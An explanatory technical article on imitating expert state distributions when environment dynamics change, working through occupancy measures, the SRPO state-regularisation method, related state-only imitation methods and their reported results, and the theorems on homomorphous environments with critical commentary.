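# Why imitating expert state distributions can fail when environment dynamics change

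## What it means to imitate a distribution of states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. Imitation learning replaces some or all of the trial and error with recordings of an expert doing the task. The recordings usually come from the environment in which the agent will work. When they come from a different one, such as an older simulator, another robot or a quieter road, the expert's actions may no longer have the same effects. Several researchers have therefore proposed using only the states the expert passed through and how much time the expert spent in each. The agent then earns what reward it can in the new environment while staying close to that pattern. This works if the best states are the same in both environments, but it can mislead the agent if a hazard has moved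 or the traffic has grown denser.

### The basic terms

When a car has to cross a junction and park on the far side, the *state* s describes the situation at one moment, including the car's position, its speed and the vehicles nearby. The *action* a is what the driver does next, such as pressing the accelerator. The *dynamics* T(s'|s,a) give the probability of each next state s' after action a in state s. For a car, they cover the engine, the tyres, the road surface and the behaviour of everybody else on the road. The *reward* r(s,a,s') is a number assigned to each step, for example positive for being in the parking space and strongly negative for a collision. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces a reward for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its undiscounted value.

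A *policy* π assigns a probability to each action in each state. Its *return* is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects. The *value* V(s) is the return from state s onwards, and the *Q-value* Q(s,a) is the return from s when the first action is a and the policy chooses every later action. The optimal policy has the highest return from the starting states. It depends on the dynamics as well as the reward.

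### Where a policy spends its time

The *state distribution* of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends in each state:

d(s) = (1−γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here P(s_t = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t. The weights γ^t add up to 1/(1−γ), so the factor 1−γ makes the values of d(s) add up to 1. If the drive ends after each step with probability 1−γ, d(s) is the probability that the car is in state s when it ends. Other names for d in the literature are "occupancy" and "stationary state distribution". *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes occupancy as a relative frequency of visits, with later visits discounted more.

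A three-state version of the drive shows the arithmetic. The car starts at the junction (A), is crossing it one step later (B), and from the second step on is parked (C) for good. State C is *absorbing*: the car never leaves it. With γ = 0.9:

- d(A) = 0.1 × 1 = 0.10
- d(B) = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- d(C) = 0.1 × (0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 0.1 × 8.1 = 0.81

Most of the weight is on the state where the car ends up, and the whole route accounts for 0.19. If each step spent parked earns a reward of 1 and every other step earns 0, the return is d(C)/(1−γ) = 8.1. More generally, when the reward depends only on the state, the state distribution determines the return, which is a large part of why imitating it is appealing.

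### When the dynamics change

Suppose now that the junction ices over. The driver presses the accelerator in A as before, but half the time the wheels spin and the car stays where it is. The policy, states, actions and reward are unchanged, but the shares in d become roughly 0.18 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.74 for C, and the return drops to about 7.4.

The dynamics enter through a bookkeeping identity that every state distribution has to satisfy, the Bellman flow constraint:

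d(s') = (1−γ) ρ(s') + γ Σ d(s) π(a|s) T(s'|s,a), summed over s and a

where ρ is the distribution of starting states. The share of a state is what starts there plus what flows in from elsewhere, and the flow runs through T. On ice the constraint for A reads d(A) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × d(A), which gives 0.18. So d belongs to a policy and an environment together, and a distribution that satisfies the constraint under one T may satisfy it under no policy at all when T changes.

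A *dynamics shift* is a difference in dynamics between environments that share states, actions and reward function. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish it from changes in the starting states, the observations, the reward and the way a policy runs on its hardware. In their example, obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule produce no shift, however much the scene changes, but replacing that rule with random moves does. On this account, a change in the states an agent visits is a consequence of a shift rather than the shift itself.

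Many environments differ in only one physical or structural quantity, such as gravity, traffic density or the position of a hazard. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) named such families. (A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, dynamics, a reward, a discount factor and a starting distribution.) One hidden parameter θ selects the dynamics T_θ, and everything else stays fixed. In the icy example, θ is the road's grip. The *source environment* is the family member that the expert data comes from, and the *target environment* is the one where the learner has to perform.

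### Copying actions and copying states

The simplest form of imitation is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes its classical weakness as compounding error. A small mistake takes the learner into states the expert never demonstrated, where its next prediction is likely to be worse. Adversarial imitation, a later family of methods, instead trains the learner until its distribution over state-action pairs resembles the expert's.

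Imitating actions in either way assumes unchanged dynamics. In the survey *Learning from Observation*, Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) state that the expert and imitator need identical action spaces and next-state probabilities. They doubt that even two robots of the same make meet this requirement, since a mechanical fault, a draining battery, a slippery floor or a heavier load is enough to violate it.

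In an invented example, full pressure on the accelerator adds 2 metres per second every second in the source car but only 1 in the target car. The expert presses for three seconds in the source car and reaches 6 metres per second. A learner that copies the expert's pedal movements in the target car reaches only 3, so it enters the junction in a state that never appears in the expert's record of junctions. A learner that aims for the expert's speeds has to work out its own pedal movements, which here means pressing for twice as long.

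That second approach is *state-only imitation*, which means learning to reproduce an expert's states or state sequences without copying the actions. Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, motivate it with a car whose gear transmission differs slightly from that of the car in the human demonstrations. They argue that the same action from the same state leads to different next states in the two cars, so expert actions are of little use even if recorded. In simulation, they also found that an expert policy for a four-legged walker, trained under ordinary gravity, did badly when they ran it unchanged at half gravity.

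Removing the actions from the demonstrations was not enough to solve the problem. In the same set-up, Gangwani and Peng gave state-only demonstrations to GAIL, a standard adversarial method. GAIL learned well when gravity matched the expert's but failed when gravity was halved. Their solution adds an intermediate step in which the learner imitates whichever of its own past trajectories have states most like the expert's. The learner knows which actions produced these trajectories, and they are feasible under its dynamics because it has already carried them out.

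Some state-only methods match pairs of consecutive states (s, s'), which preserves the order of events, but a pair may be impossible in the target environment. For example, the source car goes from standstill to 2 metres per second in one second, and the weaker car cannot accelerate that fast. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) identifies such infeasible steps as the reason matching pairs becomes hard to optimise when dynamics differ.

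Matching single states is a weaker demand. The weaker car does pass through 2 metres per second, only a second later. But the demand can also be too weak, as Burnwal and colleagues show with an expert that moves clockwise around a circle and an imitator that moves anticlockwise. Both visit every point equally often, so their state distributions agree perfectly while their behaviour is opposite. (If the state included the direction of travel, the two distributions would come apart, so a good deal hangs on what the designer puts into the state.)

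### Reward with a reference distribution

Pure imitation ignores the reward and so offers no reason to do better than the expert. *State regularisation* keeps the reward and uses the expert's states as a restraint: the learner maximises reward while paying a penalty for distance from a reference state distribution, written ζ (zeta). Xue, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *State Regularized Policy Optimization on Data with Dynamics Shift*, the paper that introduced the method SRPO, pose the problem as a constrained one:

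maximise E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})] subject to D_KL(d‖ζ) < ε

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL(d‖ζ) = Σ d(s) log(d(s)/ζ(s)). It is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as the learner spends more time in states that have low probability under the reference. If the learner visits any state where ζ(s) = 0, the divergence is infinite.

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a sum of rewards and have no slot for such a bound, so the next step is to turn the bound into a reward. Because d(s) is itself a discounted sum over time, the divergence is one too:

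D_KL(d‖ζ) = (1−γ) E[Σ γ^t log(d(s_t)/ζ(s_t))]

Dividing the bound by 1−γ gives E[Σ γ^t log(d(s_t)/ζ(s_t))] < ε/(1−γ). A Lagrange multiplier β ≥ 0 now puts a price on breaking it. Multiplying the constraint by β and subtracting it from the objective leaves

E[Σ γ^t ( r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + β log(ζ(s_t)/d(s_t)) )] + βε/(1−γ)

The last term does not depend on the policy, so it drops out of the maximisation. This leaves the original problem with an extra reward, β log(ζ(s)/d(s)), at every step. The extra reward is positive in states where the learner spends less time than the reference and negative where it spends more.

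For the icy junction, with the dry-road distribution as ζ, the quantities are these:

| State | ζ(s), dry road | d(s), on ice | ζ(s)/d(s) | log(ζ(s)/d(s)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at the junction | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.55 | −0.60 |
| B, crossing | 0.09 | 0.08 | 1.10 | +0.10 |
| C, parked | 0.81 | 0.74 | 1.10 | +0.10 |

With β = 0.1, the learner's extra reward is −0.06 for each step at the junction and about 0.01 for each step elsewhere. If a gentler touch on the accelerator would get the car moving sooner, the learner earns more by using it. If no action gives the car better than even odds of moving, no policy can bring the share of A below 0.18, and hesitating only raises it. The divergence then stays at or above about 0.03, so no policy can satisfy a tighter bound.

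The multiplier β is the *regularisation weight*. At β = 0 the method is ordinary reinforcement learning, and as β grows it approaches pure imitation of states. In theory β follows from the chosen ε, but in practice Xue and colleagues, who call it λ, tune it and use values of 0.1 or 0.3. A fixed β pushes the policy toward ζ even when ζ does not suit the target.

### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

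Nobody can write down ζ(s) or d(s) for a real driving task, where the states are continuous and have many dimensions. The extra reward needs only their ratio, however, and a classifier can estimate that from samples. The recipe takes two sets of states, one drawn from ζ and the other from the learner's own recent experience, and trains a network D to output a number near 1 for the first set and near 0 for the second. For any state s, training pushes D(s) towards the value that maximises

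ζ(s) log D(s) + d(s) log(1−D(s))

Setting the derivative to zero gives ζ(s)/D(s) = d(s)/(1−D(s)), and so

D(s)/(1−D(s)) = ζ(s)/d(s)

At the icy junction, the ideal classifier outputs 0.10/(0.10 + 0.18), or about 0.35, and 0.35/0.65 gives the 0.55 in the table, up to rounding. Training then alternates between the policy and the classifier, since every change in the policy changes d and therefore the ratio.

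The identity holds for a perfectly trained classifier and two sets of equal size. Unequal sets multiply the ratio by a constant, which adds the same amount to the logarithm in every state. Poor overlap is a more serious problem. If the learner cannot reproduce what the expert did, a powerful classifier can separate the two sets perfectly, and *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* points out that its output then gives the learner no useful direction. The published SRPO procedure also departs slightly from the derivation. Its algorithm listing adds D/(1−D) itself to the reward, while the accompanying text specifies the logarithm. The raw ratio is never negative, so under the listing a state far from the reference receives almost no added reward instead of a penalty.

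### A reference from another environment

The derivation holds for any reference distribution ζ, good or bad, and a well-trained classifier will estimate the ratio equally well for either. In state regularisation across environments, ζ is the *optimal state distribution* of the source, which is the state distribution of the best policy there. The 2023 paper justifies this choice by observing that the best policies in similarly structured environments tend to visit similar states, even where their actions differ. *Policy Regularization on Globally Accessible States in Cross-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Xue, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which has the same first author, disputes how widely that observation applies. It argues that some expert states become unreachable when the dynamics change, and that expert trajectories can then mislead the learner.

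The dry-road reference was harmless on ice because parking soon is still the best thing to do there, even if the car cannot match the expert's timing. Other shifts change what is best, and the extra reward would then draw the learner towards states that were good only in the source, against the target environment's own reward. So ζ, which describes the best use of time in the source, may not be the right reference in the target.

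## The case for reusing expert states in a new environment

The argument for taking a reference distribution from another environment starts from the premise that rewards usually depend more on states than on actions. Passengers care whether the car arrives, and hardly at all how far the driver pressed the pedal, which matters only through the dynamics. If the dynamics change, a recorded pedal movement can become worthless, while an empty parking space stays as desirable as before.

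The argument is exact when the reward depends only on the state, because the state distribution then fixes the return whatever the dynamics. A learner in another environment that reproduces the dry-road expert's d, by whatever actions, earns the same 8.1. Copied actions come with no such guarantee, as the icy junction showed. (Rewards for simulated robots usually include a small charge for effort, which turns the equality into a near-equality.)

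The guarantee has two gaps. The learner may be unable to reproduce d under its own dynamics, and 8.1 may be lower than what is achievable in the target environment. If both gaps are small, expert states are worth reusing. They also have practical advantages. Film of a person doing a task shows the states but not the muscle commands. States from many environments can also be pooled, whereas an action is informative only together with the dynamics under which it was recorded.

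### State-only methods before SRPO

Christiano, Shah and colleagues (2016) gave an early statement of this view in *Transfer from Simulation to Real World through Learning Deep Inverse Dynamics Model*. They wanted real robots to use policies trained in a simulator, and they assumed that the simulated sequence of states would remain reasonable in reality even if the controls did not. At every step, their method computes the state that the policy's action would produce in the simulator. The robot then executes the action that an inverse dynamics model predicts will lead to that state. This model is a network trained on experience in the target environment.

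They first tested the method between pairs of simulators that differed in properties such as mass, friction and link length. The unmodified expert policy worked when the differences were small but not when they were large, while the adapted policy did well in both cases. They limited their claim to environments that differ mainly in details of friction, contact, mass and geometry, which don't change the task's goal.

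Gangwani and Peng's learner imitates its own most expert-like trajectories. It finds these by comparing distributions of single states with the Wasserstein metric, which is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A critic network, trained to estimate this distance, scores each state, and a trajectory's score is the average over its states. A buffer keeps the five best-scoring trajectories. The expert data is one recording of 1,000 states, without actions.

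Gangwani and Peng tested this method, I2L, on four simulated robots with half the gravity, twice the body density or three times the joint friction of the expert's environment, averaging eight runs for each combination. The comparison methods included GAIfO, which matches pairs of consecutive states. I2L scored higher in ten of the twelve reported combinations of robot and change. With the two-legged Half-Cheetah at half gravity, for example, I2L scored 4,155 and GAIfO 1,518. Two methods that also received the expert's actions generally scored lower than I2L, which is fairly direct evidence that those actions were no longer useful.

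The results give weaker support to state matching in general. When the body density doubled on Half-Cheetah, the score of GAIL-S, a version of GAIL that also matches single states, fell from 5,974 to 923, while I2L's fell from 5,240 to 3,975. Both methods had the same expert states, so performance depended a good deal on how the learner used them. I2L did not always succeed either. On the four-legged Ant at half gravity, it scored 1,617, about half its score of 3,320 under unchanged dynamics.

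*State Alignment-based Imitation Learning* (Liu, Ling and colleagues, 2020) gives an intuitive example in which a slow robot has to get through a maze after watching a fast one. The slow robot cannot execute the fast robot's actions, but the demonstration still shows the way through. The paper's method, SAIL, matches states at two scales. Locally, one network predicts the next state the demonstrator would visit, and an inverse dynamics model turns that prediction into an action. Globally, the learner earns a reward for keeping its overall distribution of states close to the demonstrator's, again measured by the Wasserstein metric.

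They needed both parts because the global term alone cannot set the learner's pace. As they point out, an expert that runs a hundred fast cycles has roughly the same state distribution as a learner that runs ten slow ones in the same time. In an ablation on two robots with unchanged dynamics, the version with only the global term did worst. This suggests that some of the value in expert states lies in their order, which a state distribution does not capture.

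"State Alignment-based Imitation Learning" tests its method, SAIL, on heavy, light and disabled versions of Ant and of a swimming robot, with the disabled versions differing in limb or body length. SAIL scored highest in four of the six cases. On the disabled Ant, it scored 3,306 and behaviour cloning scored 1,042, while the two adversarial methods had negative scores. But on the light Ant, which had a tenth of the normal density, behaviour cloning scored 4,937 to SAIL's 4,335, so expert actions can evidently still work after quite a large physical change.

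In the hardest test, an Ant learned to cross a maze from demonstrations by a point mass, which has no legs. The two bodies have only their position on the floor in common, so Liu and colleagues matched those two coordinates and used the Ant's inverse dynamics model to determine how to move its legs. After a million training steps, the Ant reached the far side in 80 per cent of attempts. The point mass's route was still useful to the Ant because the maze was identical for both.

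*Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity*, the 2022 paper that attributed the trouble with matching state pairs to infeasible steps, illustrates the point on a grid. The expert moves diagonally from the bottom-left corner to the top-right, but the learner can only move horizontally or vertically. It can visit every square on the expert's path, along with some neighbouring squares, but it cannot reproduce any of the expert's steps. The proposed method, AILO, trains an intermediate policy, called the advisor, to choose the feasible action in each expert state whose result is closest to the expert's next state. The learner then imitates the advisor, so AILO matches a feasible approximation of the expert's transitions.

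*Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* tests four methods on fifteen combinations of robot and physical change, scoring each as a fraction of the expert's return in its own environment. The average scores are 0.56 for AILO, 0.51 for I2L, 0.47 for VAIL, which matches single states, and 0.42 for GAIfO, which matches transitions. This order is consistent with the idea that imitators should not be required to reproduce the expert's exact transitions, although VAIL also differs from GAIfO in other ways. Each method was best or tied for best in at least one combination.

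None of these imitation learners had access to the task's reward. For Ant at half gravity, AILO scored 0.02, while ordinary reinforcement learning with the real reward reached 0.75 in the same environment. The task was therefore feasible, but AILO failed to learn it through imitation. This is a reason to keep the reward and use expert states only as an aid.

### The pendulum and the video feed

Xue and colleagues proposed SRPO in 2023 to make better use of data collected under different dynamics. Suppose a robot has practised under five different gravities. A common approach is to train a *context encoder*, a network that infers the current dynamics from recent steps and passes a summary to the policy. In their view this wastes data, because the policy for one gravity learns little from experience under the other four. Another approach, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded transitions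 that are likely in the target environment, but it requires knowing the target's dynamics. Xue and colleagues instead looked for something that all the environments have in common, and proposed the optimal state distribution.

Their main illustration is an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor at the pivot has to balance upright. They trained one policy at gravity 5 and another at gravity 10 until neither improved further, then estimated how often each combination of angle and speed occurred in the recorded data. Both policies spent most of their time at small angles and low speeds, but the torques they applied most often were different. A second pair of policies, trained with half and double the normal friction, showed the same pattern.

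Balancing a rod requires different actions under different gravity. If a 1-kilogram rod has its centre of mass half a metre from the pivot and leans 0.1 radians from the vertical, gravity pulls it over with a torque of m·g·l·sin θ, which is about 0.25 newton-metres at gravity 5 and 0.50 at gravity 10. A motor that applies the torque recorded at the lower gravity will let the rod fall at the higher one. The goal in both cases is still an upright, motionless rod.

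The pendulum is a favourable case, though, because its reward fixes the best state in advance and that state can be reached under both gravities. Time near the balance point dominates the plots, much as the parked state took 0.81 of the weight in the three-state drive, so differences in how the rod got there hardly show. Xue and colleagues also compare the density plots only visually, without reporting a distance between the two distributions.

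The other example is a video app. Users have different tastes, so they react differently to the same recommendation, which makes taste part of the dynamics. The system has to recommend different videos to different people, but the desired states are the same for everyone, with users pressing "like" or "save" and continuing to watch. The example works because the state describes the user's engagement. If it also recorded the topic of the current video, the best state distribution would be different for a football fan and a cook.

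Xue and colleagues back the intuition with theorems for environments that share the same one-step reachability.

### How SRPO builds its reference

SRPO is an addition to an existing learning algorithm. In the offline version, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, the base algorithm is MAPLE, which has a context encoder and supplements the recordings with simulated experience. Each round of training goes as follows:

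1. The current policy acts for a set number of steps, using the encoder's summary of the dynamics, and the algorithm stores the resulting transitions. It then updates the encoder in MAPLE's usual way.
2. The algorithm draws a batch from the recordings and the new transitions together, and ranks its states by the value that the current value network assigns to them.
3. It labels the top share ρ of the batch as reference states and the remainder as ordinary states. (This ρ is a plain fraction, unrelated to the starting distribution in the flow constraint.) Xue and colleagues set it to 0.5 for data that mixes medium and expert performance, and to 0.2 in their other experiments.
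4. A classifier D trains on the two groups, with outputs near 1 for reference states.
5. The algorithm adds β times the classifier's ratio D/(1−D), or its logarithm in the version that follows the derivation, to the reward of each transition in the batch.
6. A standard reinforcement learning method, soft actor-critic, updates the policy and the value network on the altered rewards.

The online version works the same way on top of CaDM, another algorithm with a context encoder, and fills both groups from the agent's own stored experience.

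Nobody hands this procedure an optimal state distribution. It uses high-value states as a substitute, and Xue and colleagues defend the substitution with a probabilistic argument. They attach to each step t a yes-or-no variable O_t, meaning that the state at that step is optimal. The probability of "yes" is max exp(γ^t (r(s_t,a) − R_max)), with the maximum taken over actions a, where R_max is the largest possible reward. They then treat ζ as the distribution of states given that every O_t is "yes". Bayes' rule gives

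ζ(s)/d(s) = P(every O_t is yes | s) / P(every O_t is yes)

The numerator has one factor for the steps from s onwards and another for the steps before s. The first factor behaves like a softened version of the value V(s), so a state with an above-average value is more likely to belong to ζ. The derivation omits the second factor, on the grounds that it has little influence and is hard to model.

The three-state drive shows the effect of this omission. With a reward of 1 for each step spent parked and γ = 0.9, the values are 10 for the parked state C, 9 for B and 8.1 for the junction A. Ranking by value puts A last, even though every optimal drive starts there and the optimal state distribution gives it a share of 0.10. A state has a high value when the car can expect high future reward from it, even if the best policy spends little time there. The error is harmless in this example because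 the car has to start at A whatever the extra reward, and a lower reward there only encourages it to leave.

A second approximation concerns the ordinary states. In the derivation, the classifier compares ζ with the learner's own distribution d. In the algorithm, both groups come from one batch of mixed data. A well-trained classifier then learns something simpler: how often a given state, when it turns up in a batch, lands in the top share. Two invented states show the effect at β = 0.1:

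| How often the state ranks in the top share | D/(1−D) | Added reward, raw ratio | Added reward, logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 4.0 | +0.40 | +0.14 |
| 5 per cent | 0.05 | +0.005 | −0.29 |

The reference therefore consists of high-value states from mixed data, and its quality is limited by the data and the value estimates. Even if no policy in the recordings performed well, the algorithm still labels the best fifth of their states as worth seeking. If one environment supplied most of the recordings, its states will dominate the reference. This matters little when the environments have similar optimal states, because good states from any source are then good in the target.

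### SRPO's results on simulated robots

Xue and colleagues tested the online version on a pendulum and three simulated robots, under one, three or five values of gravity. Training time grew with the number of gravities, so the agent had the same amount of data for each. With a single gravity, adding SRPO to CaDM made little difference. With five, CaDM with SRPO clearly outperformed CaDM alone, which did worse than it had with three. This is the pattern to expect if the benefit comes from sharing information between environments.

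The offline experiments used three robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah. Each had four datasets, ranging from random behaviour to a mixture of medium and expert performance. The data combined recordings from the standard simulator with recordings under altered gravity and altered density of the surrounding fluid. Xue and colleagues trained each method with four random seeds, tested the final policy at every parameter value, and averaged the results. On their scale, a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 1.

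MAPLE with SRPO averaged 0.61 over the twelve datasets. MAPLE alone averaged 0.53, and MAPLE with DARA, a method that reuses data from other dynamics through importance sampling, averaged 0.54. Breaking their scores down by robot shows where the gain came from:

| Robot (average of four datasets) | MAPLE | MAPLE with DARA | MAPLE with SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Hopper | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
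| HalfCheetah | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| All twelve datasets | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Nearly all of SRPO's advantage over DARA comes from Hopper, a one-legged robot, and most of that comes from one medium-quality dataset, where SRPO scored 1.03 and DARA 0.40. DARA did better on Walker2d. Xue and colleagues suggest that Walker2d and HalfCheetah have several equally good ways of moving, each with its own state distribution. If the recordings show one gait and the learner is developing another, imitating the recordings pulls it away from a good solution. Hopper has fewer moving parts and so fewer alternative gaits. This explanation is plausible, and it exposes a weakness in the premise, because even one fixed environment may have no single optimal state distribution to copy.

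The 0.61 average also depends on choosing β separately for each dataset, using the better of two regularisation weights, 0.1 and 0.3. With β fixed at 0.1, the average is 0.54, and at 0.3 it is 0.53, about level with MAPLE alone. On Hopper's medium-quality data, raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the score from 0.53 to 1.03. Someone who can try both weights in the target environment can get the full gain, but committing to one beforehand should bring little gain on average on these tasks.

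Xue and colleagues also tested two variants of the method. In the first, the classifier saw state-action pairs instead of states, and the average fell to 0.54. They attribute the drop to actions that suited other dynamics, which is in line with the pendulum plots. However, state regularisation also averages 0.54 with a fixed weight of 0.1, so the comparison clearly favours states only if both versions had the same freedom to choose β. In the second variant, they split the batch at random instead of by value. The average was 0.47, below MAPLE alone, which suggests that an uninformative reference hurts performance and that ranking by value contributes to the method's gains.

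The case for SRPO is stronger when data are scarce, because an agent with little experience of its own has more to gain from good states in other environments. Xue and colleagues repeated six of the offline tasks with a third of the data. SRPO averaged 0.58, against 0.39 for MAPLE and 0.44 for MAPLE with DARA. Its lead over MAPLE was about 0.19, compared with about 0.09 on the same tasks with full data.

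Their last test varied the quality of the reference. They estimated state distributions from a random, a medium and an expert policy in the standard Hopper environment, and used each one to regularise a learner in a version with ten times the density. The returns were as follows:

| Reference states from | Standard Hopper | Ten times the density |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 121 | 44 |
| Medium policy | 2,178 | 913 |
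| Expert policy | 3,819 | 3,748 |

The learner that used expert states as its reference earned a return in the denser environment within 2 per cent of the figure for the standard one. This is the strongest single result supporting the view that good states carry over between dynamics. The test had no learner without a reference, so it ranks the three references but doesn't measure how much the best one helped. The learner with a return of 44 earned almost nothing even though it still had the task's reward to guide it, which suggests that a poor reference can outweigh the reward.

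## When two environments share their optimal states

SRPO relies on the premise that the best policies visit similar states under different dynamics. This premise is provable for one simple class of environments, and the proof is short enough that its assumptions are easy to see.

### One map, different controls

A delivery robot in a hall has to reach a loading dock. A short corridor takes it there in two steps and a long one in three. The robot earns a reward of 1 on arrival and nothing before, so at γ = 0.9 the short route is worth 0.9 and the long one 0.81. The command "left" sends it into the short corridor. Then a technician swaps two wires, and "left" sends it into the long one. A robot that copied the old commands would now take the long corridor. The short corridor is still the best route, and only the command for it has changed.

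The same reasoning works for any two environments that meet four conditions:

- Transitions are deterministic, so each action a in state s leads to exactly one next state, written T(s,a).
- From every state, the same next states are one step away in both environments.
- The reward depends only on the state before the step and the state after it.
- Every state has a single best next state.

Write N(s) for the set of states one step away from s. Choosing an action then amounts to choosing a member of N(s), and the value of the best policy satisfies

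V(s) = max [ r(s,s') + γV(s') ], with the maximum taken over s' in N(s)

This equation doesn't contain T or the actions, and it has only one solution when rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. Both environments therefore have the same value and the same best next state at every state. They also share their starting states, so the two optimal policies follow the same path and have the same d, though they may use different actions to follow it.

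Requiring a single best next state rules out ties. If both corridors took two steps, the source expert might use one while an optimal policy in the target used the other. The expert's states would still be optimal in the target, but other states would be equally good.

### Homomorphous environments and the action gap

Xue and colleagues call two environments *homomorphous* if they agree on one-step reachability. Formally, for every pair of states s and s',

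Σ T₁(s'|s,a) > 0 exactly when Σ T₂(s'|s,a) > 0, summed over all actions a

The sum is positive if at least one action can lead from s to s'. Their example is a set of pendulums of different lengths, all of which can reach the upright position from an off-centre one. (Getting upright usually takes many steps, though, and the definition is about single steps.)

To allow for charges for effort, their Theorem 4.3 lets the reward depend on the action too. It uses four quantities:

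- The action-cost constant L limits how fast the reward can change with the action when both states are fixed: |r(s,a₁,s') − r(s,a₂,s')| ≤ L|a₁ − a₂|.
- The dynamics difference ε limits how far apart the next states can be when an agent takes the same action in both environments: |T(s,a) − T'(s,a)| < ε. (From here on ε has this meaning, and δ is the bound on the divergence between state distributions.)
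- The inverse-Lipschitz constant K limits how different two actions can be if they lead to nearby states: |a₁ − a₂| ≤ K|T(s,a₁) − T(s,a₂)|.
- The action gap Δ is the least an agent can lose by taking one wrong action and acting optimally afterwards. It is the minimum of V(s) − Q(s,a) over all environments considered, all states and all non-optimal actions.

The optimal state distributions of two homomorphous environments are then equal if

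Δ > (2−γ)LKε/(1−γ)

With L = 0 the right-hand side is zero, so any positive gap is enough, as on the robot's map. With a larger L, a change in dynamics can make the old route take too much effort to remain optimal. If "right" carries an energy penalty of 0.1 for the delivery robot and "left" carries none, swapping the wires lowers the short route's value to 0.8, just below the long route's 0.81. The condition excludes such reversals by requiring every wrong action to lose more value than the change in effort could save.

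The proof starts by comparing values. Suppose state s is worth at least as much under T as under T'. Under T, the best action a* leads to some state s'. Because the environments are homomorphous, some action â leads from s to the same s' under T'. Under T, â would lead to a state within ε of s', so a* and â differ by at most Kε and their rewards by at most LKε. The difference in value at s is therefore at most LKε plus γ times the difference at s'. Repeating the argument along the path gives

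|V_T(s) − V_T'(s)| ≤ LKε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = LKε/(1−γ)

Now suppose the best next state from s is s̄ under T but a different state under T'. An agent under T' can still go to s̄, but that choice is not optimal, so it loses at least Δ. Yet its reward for the step is within LKε of the reward under T, and the value of s̄ is within LKε/(1−γ) of its value under T. The loss is therefore at most

LKε + γLKε/(1−γ) = LKε/(1−γ)

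If Δ is larger than this, the two claims contradict each other, so the best next states must coincide everywhere, as must the state distributions.

This sum also shows that the factor 2−γ in the published condition is unnecessary. Xue and colleagues add the same two terms but get (2−γ)LKε/(1−γ), which is slightly too large. The theorem is still true, but its condition is about 1 per cent stricter than necessary at γ = 0.99.

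Their values of L and K show roughly how large the action gap has to be. They took L from the effort term in each robot's reward. To estimate K, they slightly changed each action in 50,000 recorded transitions and measured how far the next state moved. Hopper has L = 0.001 and K = 3.45, while the four-legged Ant has L = 0.5 and K = 0.69. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the action gap has to exceed about 0.035 for Hopper and 3.5 for Ant, whose largest single-step reward is 6.

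However, a sample of transitions cannot establish a worst case, and in some states no finite K exists. For example, a robot pushing against a wall ends up in the same place whether it pushes gently or hard.

### What an approximate match guarantees

Learners rarely reproduce a state distribution exactly. Theorem 4.2 covers a policy whose state distribution in the target is within a KL divergence of δ from the source's optimal one. With R_max as the largest possible size of a single reward, the theorem gives

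policy's return ≥ best return in the target − (LKε + 2L + √2·R_max·√δ)/(1−γ)

Each term comes from one step of the proof:

1. The best returns in the two environments differ by at most LKε/(1−γ), by the comparison of values above.
2. Some policy in the target reproduces the source's optimal state distribution exactly. Its actions may differ from the expert's, but actions run from −1 to 1, so they differ by at most 2 and the reward by at most 2L per step.
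3. The learner's state distribution is close to that policy's. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of δ limits the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions to √(2δ), and this costs at most R_max·√(2δ) per step.

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0 and a divergence of 0.01, the constants that Xue and colleagues list lead to these losses:

| Robot | L | R_max | Loss from actions | Loss from imperfect match | Total | Maximum return |
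|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.001 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 54 | 54 | 380 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 4.8 | 20 | 68 | 88 | 480 |
| Ant | 0.5 | 6.0 | 100 | 85 | 185 | 600 |

The guarantee for Hopper is reasonably informative, since the policy can fall short of the best return by at most about 14 per cent of the maximum. Halving that loss requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. For Ant, more than half of the possible loss comes from the action term and would remain even if the divergence were zero. Xue and colleagues do not report divergences for their trained policies, so it is unclear how close any of them came to 0.01.

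The paper's bound grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ), while a comparable earlier bound grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ)². At γ = 0.99, these factors are 100 and 10,000. Part of the improvement comes from the paper's premise that the divergence between discounted state distributions is small, which already restricts the policy's behaviour over the whole run.

The figure for Ant is too optimistic. The listed L is the coefficient in the effort term −0.5|a|², but the slope of that term reaches twice the coefficient at the ends of the action range. Ant also has eight motors, so its effort penalty can vary by 4 in a single step, whereas 2L allows for only 1. Replacing 2L with 4 gives a possible loss of about 485 out of 600, which makes the guarantee very weak.

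A learner that can follow the expert's exact steps from state to state has a better bound. By the argument used to compare the values, its actions are within Kε of the expert's, rather than only within 2. Its total loss is therefore at most 2LKε/(1−γ), which for Ant at ε = 0.1 is about 7 with the listed constants and 14 with L doubled. So when transitions are deterministic, reachability is equal and the dynamics are similar, following the expert's route is nearly optimal even for a robot whose actions carry a large reward penalty.

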